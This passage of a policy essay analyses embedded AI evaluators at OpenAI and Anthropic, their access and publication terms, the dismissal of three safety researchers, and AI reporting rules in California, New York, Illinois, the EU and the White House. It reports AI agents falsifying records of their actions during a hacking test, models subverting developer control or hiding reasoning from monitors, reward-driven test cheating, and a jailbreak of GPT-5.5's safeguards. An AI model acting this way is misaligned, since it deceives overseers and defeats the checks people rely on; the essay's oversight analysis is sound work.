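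METR refuses payment, so it need not fear losing a customer, but it can still fear losing access. A WANO team has less reason to worry about access because every member has to host WANO's reviews, even if it disliked the last one. OpenAI had no obligation to invite anyone in July, and other companies whose agents escape have none either.

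## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI: who decides what is published

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to match him. Both companies were promising outside reviewers far more than the six days METR had spent at OpenAI. Amodei said that month that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters, and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), republished by Boise State Public Radio, reports that Altman also pledged "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems.

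A company can promise an evaluator editorial independence without promising access to evidence. An evaluator with full control of its report can still write only about what the company lets it see, so the company could withhold much of the evidence and have no need to edit the report. METR's August findings changed considerably once OpenAI supplied fuller data.

### What the evaluators asked for

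More than 100 researchers set out five conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The number of signatories later passed 200 and included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field. They wanted the following:

- Evaluators are independent of the company, keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
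- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them share where their conclusions differ.
- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
- The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on continued funding even if they report some.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including candid one-to-one conversations with relevant employees. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

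The signatories accepted some redaction, but the company would have a limited time to request it and could do so only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.

They wanted standards to make such conditions routine, and gave the example of AEF-1, a set of terms for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum publishes. The Forum counts METR's May report on four companies among the early uses of AEF-1. If evaluators describe their working conditions under one standard, readers can compare how much each evaluator could see.

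Later that month, Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, also argued that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested.

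A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed a design in which the developer would make specific claims about safety, and evaluators would try to verify or refute them and report publicly. Apollo warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions.

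### What the companies asked for

Two people familiar with the evaluators' negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI told Reuters that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators could publish. One of the sources said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Neither company completely denied the account. Anthropic said the description did not accurately characterise "all" of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

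The companies worried most that an evaluator's staff would carry secrets to a rival. The fear is reasonable, because an evaluator who studies how a company trains its models may learn things that are very valuable to competitors, and so few organisations can do this work that several AI companies use the same ones. METR, for example, had tested all four companies for its May report. Reuters' sources described two safeguards under discussion. Company employees would watch the embedded teams work, and an evaluator embedded at one company would be barred from working at another at the same time.

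Letting company staff sit in on interviews and requiring exclusivity would both make the reviews worse. Staff are unlikely to tell an evaluator about a colleague's mistake while another colleague is in the room, and the Forum's letter asks for one-to-one conversations for that reason or a similar one. Exclusivity would make it harder for an evaluator to compare companies, and METR needed such comparisons to draw conclusions about the industry as a whole. A cooling-off period for individual evaluators would do less damage, because their organisation could still send other people to a second company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its protocols for these assessments later included cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

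Anthropic described two sets of terms to Reuters. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate and established a working relationship. Its first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic had said in September that it was still working out what Faculty would see and how Faculty would report. It is unclear which set of terms will apply to Faculty.

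New evaluators will probably make more mistakes, but a right to comment is enough to correct them, and a right to redact is enough to protect secrets. A right to approve the whole report lets Anthropic block a finding that is accurate and discloses no secret but embarrasses the company. This right also gives a new firm a reason to soften its report, because Anthropic decides when the working relationship is good enough for the firm to get better terms. METR's investigators admitted that fear of losing future invitations had influenced their drafting, even though they did not need OpenAI's approval for their conclusions.

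OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) shows that approval rights were not new. It includes excerpts from contracts that required outside testers to submit any publication for written approval, which OpenAI said it used to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. Anything a tester discovered by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information. So did the terms of the contract, which meant testers could not reveal the restrictions without permission. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these excerpts, because readers would otherwise have had little way to know that the restrictions existed.

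### Four agreements in November

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November 2026, with Apollo, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside AI models). Apollo and Transluce published their own terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For METR and Goodfire, the table relies on OpenAI's description, which the newsletter thezvi quotes at length, and on its general rule that assessors may publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information.

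| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
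| Access | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Versions of the model saved during the run; records of its behaviour and of what monitors flagged | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests and many transcripts | Internal models and systems |
| Who reads the findings | The public, in two reports | The public | The public, for released models; a board committee, in full | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
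| What OpenAI may have removed | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information; every result on internal-only models | Confidential information |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for what it does, and alignment means that a model pursues the aims its developers intended. OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run is worth checking for problems because a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. METR can set its own priorities within the run and draw its own samples from the records. If it can sample from the full records, it should not face the kind of gaps it found in the August evidence, at least within this run.

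However, the assessment covers only that one run. In October, METR had proposed a broad survey of how badly a developer's agents might plausibly behave and asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as the example. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR and OpenAI have agreed in principle on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on what it will cover.

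Transluce's agreement has the most restrictive rule on publication. Its staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. The main model in the July attack was an unreleased research model. If Transluce found in December that such a model deceived its users during OpenAI's tests, the full report would go to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce could not make the finding public. Apollo warned in September that a model could be dangerous long before release, so this rule withholds results about some of the models that matter most. The rule also continues part of the 2025 contracts, which treated everything learned from an unreleased model as confidential.

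The committee gives Transluce an audience that METR's August terms did not mention. Its members can read the evidence that OpenAI removes from the public version, and Transluce can take a dispute to them directly if talks with OpenAI's executives fail. The public has to trust the committee to act on what it reads, much as residents near an American nuclear plant rely on the company that runs it, which receives INPO's full findings. It would help if the committee published, some months after each assessment, how many of Transluce's concerns OpenAI had dealt with.

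Goodfire's assessment resembles technical consulting. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, citing OpenAI's announcement, reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the "primary audience" and will use the findings to improve safety. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The Information reported, according to thezvi, that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But outsiders should not treat work for a client's engineers as a check on the client, even if it makes the models safer.

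As thezvi points out, none of the four will mainly examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The November assessments focus on models and the tests for them, whereas INPO's visits focus on how people run the plant. Apollo's work on monitoring does overlap with company practice.

### Apollo's terms, clause by clause

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the company's control over it or over later models:

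1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo proposed this design in September. The first of its two reports will cover training, and the second will cover the other three claims. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

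OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo found that a particular reward had taught a model to hide its reasoning from monitors, OpenAI might consider the reward a trade secret. Apollo could then publish that training had encouraged subversion and say that it had removed the details, but other researchers could not check whether it had interpreted the evidence correctly, and rival companies would not know which reward to avoid.

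The word "simply" leaves room for dispute, because an unfavourable finding can also contain real secrets. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far they prevent readers from assessing those conclusions. This goes slightly further than METR's omissions statement in August, which covered only the conclusions. The difference matters because redactions can leave a report's conclusions sound but give readers no way to check them.

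Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. If Apollo finds that week missing from the logs, it can publish the gap. If the logs are inconclusive, Apollo has to ask OpenAI, and can publish the gap if OpenAI confirms it. But if OpenAI refuses, readers learn that it refused, not what the engineer said.

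The rule reasonably gives a company some protection against rumours published under an evaluator's name, since the engineer may be wrong or may have misunderstood a planned test. A formal statement may also be more useful than an anonymous remark, because the company can be held to it later. But a refusal is hard to interpret. Suppose employees tell Apollo ten things it cannot confirm on its own, eight true and two mistaken. OpenAI rightly refuses to attest to the two mistakes, but also refuses to attest to four truths that would embarrass it. Apollo can then report six refusals, and readers cannot tell that most of them concern real problems. They would learn more if OpenAI had to state whether it thought each claim was false or merely confidential. A false denial would then be a lie on the record, which is riskier for a company than silence.

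OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or the need to protect intellectual property, and it selects the staff Apollo may interview, according to Mother Jones. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally.

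Apollo calls its right to explain these limits an essential part of the agreement, and it may be the most valuable thing that evaluators won in the autumn. Transluce has a similar right and will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. A company that expects its refusals to be published has some reason to refuse less often, as seems to have happened with METR in August.

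A list of refusals covers only what an evaluator knew to ask for. If Apollo and Transluce never learn that an OpenAI document exists, they can't report that they weren't shown it. An employee with broad access to the company's internal messages, though, might come across an unreported incident by accident.

### Measured against the pledges

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

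Against the Forum's letter, the agreements do best on transparency and worst on access. Three differences stand out besides the missing messages:

- The Forum would allow redaction to protect critical interests. Transluce's agreement covers intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could include nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees, since the point of embedding is to see what the public can't.
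- The Forum wants several evaluators and open disagreement between them. OpenAI gave its four mostly separate tasks, so two of them will seldom have looked at the same evidence and reached different conclusions.
- OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. It can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, all legitimate concerns, but the Forum's letter has no such veto.

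Transluce meets the Forum's standard on payment because it accepts none, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce will document its conditions under AEF-1, so readers can compare them with those of other evaluations.

Three of Transluce's leaders, including its chief executive Jacob Steinhardt, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity, as did a member of METR's policy staff. Two months later, Transluce and METR both accepted less than the letter called the minimum. Apollo did the same, after arguing that meaningful testing required employee-equivalent access. They had little bargaining power, since OpenAI could have chosen others or nobody, and a first assessment may lead to a better second one. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the six-week pilot with one of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would give Transluce more models,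 deeper access to the tests, and information on how the results influence release decisions. But the letter's minimum is a weak argument in the next negotiation, with OpenAI or anyone else, if its own supporters have accepted less.

OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI also presented the programme as supporting its commitment to independent assessment under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement made in September. The programme may well satisfy that commitment, which is much easier to meet than Altman's pledge because the accord did not specify how the reviews should work.

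Mother Jones was harsher and argued that an assessment is not independent when the company has the final say on much of what assessors investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Its objection has merit, but it applies to almost any review that a company can decline, including those by WANO and INPO, which also depend on their members' cooperation. The more useful comparison is with OpenAI's 2025 terms, under which evaluators needed written approval to publish anything. Since then, evaluators have gained considerable control over their conclusions but much less over their evidence.

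OpenAI also has legal reasons for caution. California sued it the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control, according to ITPro. Opposing lawyers would want to read evaluators' findings. The D.C. Circuit accepted INPO's secrecy partly because a voluntary source can stop providing information, and an AI company facing a lawsuit could do the same. Legislators therefore have a reason to decide in advance how courts may use an evaluator's report, so that companies can't use litigation as an excuse for narrow access.

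### Three dismissals and what staff will say

Around the start of October, while evaluators were still negotiating access, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for the outside investigators. OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. A research executive told staff in a memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

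The researchers dispute the charge. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property and invited OpenAI to put specific concerns in writing. In an open letter on 8 October, the three said they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, and denied being the source of a press article about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor. Wang had opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive about it, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

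Outsiders can't judge who is right, because OpenAI has not published what information it thinks the researchers mishandled. Publishing the details might reveal the information, but the company could describe the kind of conduct, such as whether the researchers sent documents to outsiders without permission or spoke too freely about topics they had general approval to discuss. If they were dismissed for sending documents, other employees would know what to avoid, but if it was for speaking too freely within an approved collaboration, other employees would be safest saying as little as possible to evaluators.

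The researchers made this point about uncertainty in their letter, writing that colleagues were now unclear about where they stood and that the company's communications had made them "afraid to speak". The researchers have a grievance, and nobody has measured whether staff have become quieter. They also claim that nearly 400 employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. If so, many people at OpenAI were willing to sign criticism before the dismissals, although signing a petition is less risky than telling an outsider about a specific failure.

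The approved list makes any loss of candor more serious. If $n$ people know about a problem and may talk to evaluators, and each would mention it with probability $s$, the chance that evaluators hear about it is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that five people know and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it. Evaluators then have an 83% chance of hearing about it. If the dismissals halve each person's chance of mentioning it to 15%, the evaluators' chance falls to 56%. If OpenAI has approved only two of the five for interview, the evaluators' chance is 51% before the dismissals and 28% after. The calculation treats each person's decision as independent, but members of a frightened team may well all stay silent, which would push the 28% lower.

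Apollo's terms protect the company by keeping most of what staff say out of print, but they protect employees less. If someone outside the approved list approaches Apollo, OpenAI learns about it before they can discuss anything of substance. When Apollo asks OpenAI to attest to something it heard, OpenAI may be able to guess the source, because only a few approved people would know. Embedded evaluators could borrow INPO's rule that reports never lead to discipline, or NASA's practice of not keeping the names of those who report. OpenAI could promise not to discipline anyone for what they tell an assessor in good faith, and let staff approach Apollo without notifying the company first. It could still keep its right to redact what Apollo publishes.

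The Forum's letter does not fill this gap. Its fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation, but the letter has no similar protection for the employees who talk to them. The letter describes its list as incomplete, and protecting these employees seems the most important addition. An evaluator who upsets a company loses a contract that may be unpaid anyway, whereas an employee who does so can lose their job.

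The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded auditors and not to use their dismissal as a pretext for ending that work. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and the November agreements show that it did not end the work. But Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. He thinks embedded auditing fails if auditors are hired "to do a specific job". Balesni recalled that in the week he left, outside auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access that Altman had publicly promised.

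Apollo could collect some evidence on staff candor without identifying anyone. It could publish how many employees it asked to interview, how many OpenAI approved, how many of the approved employees declined, and how many of the problems in its reports it first learned of from a person rather than a log. If employees rarely decline and Apollo often learns of problems from them first, the dismissals have done less harm than the three researchers fear.

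## AI safety reports that only governments or other companies see

Embedded evaluators see only what a company agrees to show them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules under which AI companies report certain risks and incidents to officials. The public usually gets a shorter or redacted version of these reports, or nothing. The US government also reviews new models before release under terms it has not published, and the leading companies have agreed to share safety information with one another.

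### What the rules require

The three state laws are closely related. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which copies much of California's wording and adds a yearly audit.

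The EU's AI Act sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A company can sign the Act's voluntary code of practice to show that it meets those duties.

| | What companies tell officials | Who receives it | What the public gets | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks and a report on each new model, with redactions; yearly anonymised incident data from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
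| New York, RAISE Act | Similar summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Frameworks and model reports as in California; a yearly report from the office from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar summaries; serious incidents within 72 hours; a redacted yearly audit from 2028 | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general | Frameworks and model reports; the redacted audit and a summary of it; yearly anonymised incident data by 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million |
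| EU code and AI Act | Safety frameworks, a report on each model, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York requires the same frameworks and model reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its incident deadline is shorter and starts from a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists the penalties. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can make rules, so it may be able to change some reporting details by itself. California's officials can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

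### What California keeps closed

California requires each large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces the risk of a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. With each new model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part.

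The company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe "the character and justification" of a redaction, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. METR had read the unredacted report before it issued its omissions statement in August. In California, the company describes its own redactions and need not say whether the missing passages would change a reader's conclusions.

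The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally, because the company doesn't have to publish a report on a model until it makes the model available to others. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, which has strong hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. During internal use, California relies on the confidential summaries, which are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. If six weeks of internal use begin at a random point in a 13-week cycle, there is only about a 46% chance that a summary will be due during them. Maheshwari and colleagues want a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would close this gap.

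Incident reports have a different gap, because California defines a "critical safety incident" so narrowly that the July attack on Hugging Face may not have been one. Three of the four kinds involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents falsified some records of their actions during a test meant to measure hacking skill, so the attack seems to meet most of this definition. But OpenAI could argue that small falsifications did not make a catastrophe more likely. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so outsiders can't use that law to find out whether OpenAI filed one.

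The state constitution requires legislators to justify any law that limits access to government records. For this exemption, they wrote that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They did not argue that confidentiality encourages candor. Their reason justifies withholding the details of an unrepaired weakness, but it is a poor reason to withhold the date of an incident, or a plain description of it several years later. Yet the exemption covers the whole report and has no time limit. Officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, where Exemption 4 would probably protect the reports too.

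From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. Most of the law's duties apply to only a few large companies, so officials may have to leave out nearly everything to avoid identifying a company. They could still publish which companies had filed their summaries on time, since filing dates are unlikely to be trade secrets. ICAO did something similar when it named the states that had not consented to publication.

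The penalty gives companies only a modest reason to report. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the worked example about nuclear reviews, a reviewer who published nothing needed a one in 13 chance of finding a flaw unaided before firms would disclose it. Cutting the penalty for concealment from 12 to 1 would raise that to one in two. California's law sets up no inspections that would give officials a chance like that of finding flaws themselves, so they depend heavily on employees coming forward.

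The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they take concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or people in the company who have the authority to deal with them. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have punished the employee in the same way anyway. This part of the law does not list outside evaluators as recipients, so it would probably not protect someone dismissed for talking to outside safety organisations, as Balesni says he was at OpenAI, although California's general whistleblower law might apply.

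### Illinois's audits

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read this material on company premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

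The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, describes important deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must also explain the audit's methods and what kind of information the auditor saw, so readers can judge how thorough the audit was. Since the main duty is to follow the company's own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass.

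Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. It sends the same redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If officials ask to see the report, the company may still redact what the law allows. Illinois officials therefore have less access than NRC inspectors, who can read an entire INPO evaluation at the plant. The law exempts any unredacted copy held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain one, but officials have no legal right to demand it.

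The company also writes the summary and chooses the redactions. It could be fined for a materially misleading statement about its compliance, but only if someone noticed. The auditor is well placed to notice, but the law does not require it to check the published version, and the company can bind it to confidentiality. Illinois could improve this at little expense by requiring the auditor to provide a statement about the omissions. The auditor would have to do this after the company makes the redactions, because it signs the report before then.

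The law may also fail to keep employees' reports to the state confidential, as intended. It exempts reports made "under Section 30" from disclosure, but the whistleblower protections are in Section 20, and Section 30 deals with something else. Unless legislators correct this, someone could argue that the exemption does not cover these reports.

### Europe's code

Companies that sign the EU's code give the AI Office far more than they publish. The code asks them to publish summaries of their framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce "systemic" risks, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Each company makes the initial judgment about what is necessary, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect the trade secrets and confidential business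 information they receive.

The AI Office can threaten much larger fines than the American states can. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million for breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models. This gives companies a stronger reason to tell officials the truth, but it doesn't help outsiders check whether they have.

Maheshwari and colleagues designed a single format for reports on internal use that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. It would save companies work and let officials compare the reports they receive. They suggest that indicators of insider threats, such as employees who might misuse a model, should mainly go to regulators in confidence. Most other indicators could then appear in a public summary.

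### The White House's secret framework

In June 2026 President Trump issued Executive Order 14409. It told a group led by the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, to write a framework for reviewing new AI models. Developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. The group finished the framework at the start of August, but the White House has not published it.

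Taking part is voluntary, and the order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the government can also compel developers. While officials were writing the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, according to the AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026). OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. About 100 organisations have approved access to new models, and nobody has published the criteria for choosing them. A developer might reasonably conclude that refusing a voluntary review would harm its business.

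The critics' main complaint is that no one outside the process can check the reviewers. A company can announce that its model has completed the government's review, but the public can't tell what the reviewers tested or whether they raised objections that the company ignored. The NRC kept INPO's reports confidential but published its own inspections, so Public Citizen had something to compare INPO's reports with. Outsiders have no comparable record for reviews under the executive order.

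Critics also say that secrecy favours insiders. The White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, according to Semafor reporting cited in The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. A company that knows what reviewers will look for can prepare while building the model, but others have to guess and may not know whether the review covers them.

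More than 25 organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. The signatories included Public Citizen, whose Critical Mass project had sued for INPO's reports four decades earlier, and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it. The government probably can't rely on Exemption 4, because its own officials wrote the framework.

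The best argument for secrecy is that publishing the framework would show hostile states and criminals what the government checks and what it misses. The Next Web points out that the administration has not made this argument publicly and that the letter does not address it. Developers could also stop just short of a published threshold, much as Barr feared that banks would game a published stress test.

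These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, and perhaps some of the thresholds, but not the number of models reviewed, how long each review took or how it ended. De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but wants yearly statistics on these points and a prompt public notice whenever a review leads to a restriction. She compares the framework with export controls on encryption. The government published the key lengths that brought a product under those controls but kept its assessment methods classified. A limit on the number of calculations used in training could play a similar role for AI, though a developer can improve a model considerably after the main training run without passing the limit. She would therefore use it only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do.

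De Mooy also wants a developer to be free to release its model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. This would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. It would also give developers a reason to delay answering reviewers' questions, so the review period should probably pause while the government waits for information the developer owes it.

Congress could settle some of this by law. De Mooy cites a report on whether a statute should require reviews of frontier models, written by the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a pending bill, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it received a report of a serious incident. Legislators would learn more, but the public would still depend on them to disclose it.

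### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that month, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

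A company could keep all three of these commitments without publishing anything. Its auditor could report to the board committee, and the public would know only that an audit had taken place. Such a private report may still improve safety, as INPO's reports to chief executives probably do. But outsiders would need to know at least who the auditor was, what it examined and whether it reached an unfavourable conclusion.

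### What government testers publish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. De Mooy writes that, days after Trump signed the executive order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model assessments. If so, the US government decided to publish less about its tests just as it was starting to see more models before release.

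AISI's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in April 2026, show what the public can gain from openness. The institute reported that the model could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Its testers also found a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting round OpenAI's safeguards, after six hours of expert work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

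Readers could learn from this how long the safeguards had lasted, but not how to defeat them. They also learned that no independent tester had confirmed the repair. OpenAI said that its own testing campaigns had confirmed it, and the company also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts, so the model may well have been safe to release. Transformer objects that the public had only OpenAI's word for it, and that the company had no obligation to listen to the testers. Publishing more would not let AISI solve the second problem, but readers could see the first only because they knew about the test that AISI could not do. Without public reports from CAISI, Americans would not know whether its testers faced the same difficulty.

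### Sharing among rivals

The companies also tell one another some things they don't tell the public. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

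The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as a jailbreak that works on several companies' products;
- threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models;
- capabilities that could do large-scale harm, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

Companies that receive this information may use it only for safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards or testing their models. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The Forum says the first year led to "concrete" improvements at member companies, but gives no examples or numbers.

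Under the agreement, members share information about particular dangers but do not inspect or grade one another. This is more like the alerts that INPO sends to plants about events elsewhere than like INPO's evaluations. A member with poor general safety practices therefore has no reason to fear a meeting like the one where nuclear executives hear one another's grades. But members probably find it easier to share a discovery, because doing so does not mean admitting a failure.

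The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors, and it wants governments to make sure that sharing does not accidentally trigger a duty to report. In California that duty begins when a company discovers a serious incident, whether or not it tells its rivals. But telling them would create a record of when it knew, which a prosecutor could use if the company reported the incident late or not at all. The company's lawyers might therefore advise it to share less. Legislators could bar the use of shared information as evidence of a late report, but excusing the company from reporting at all would go too far.

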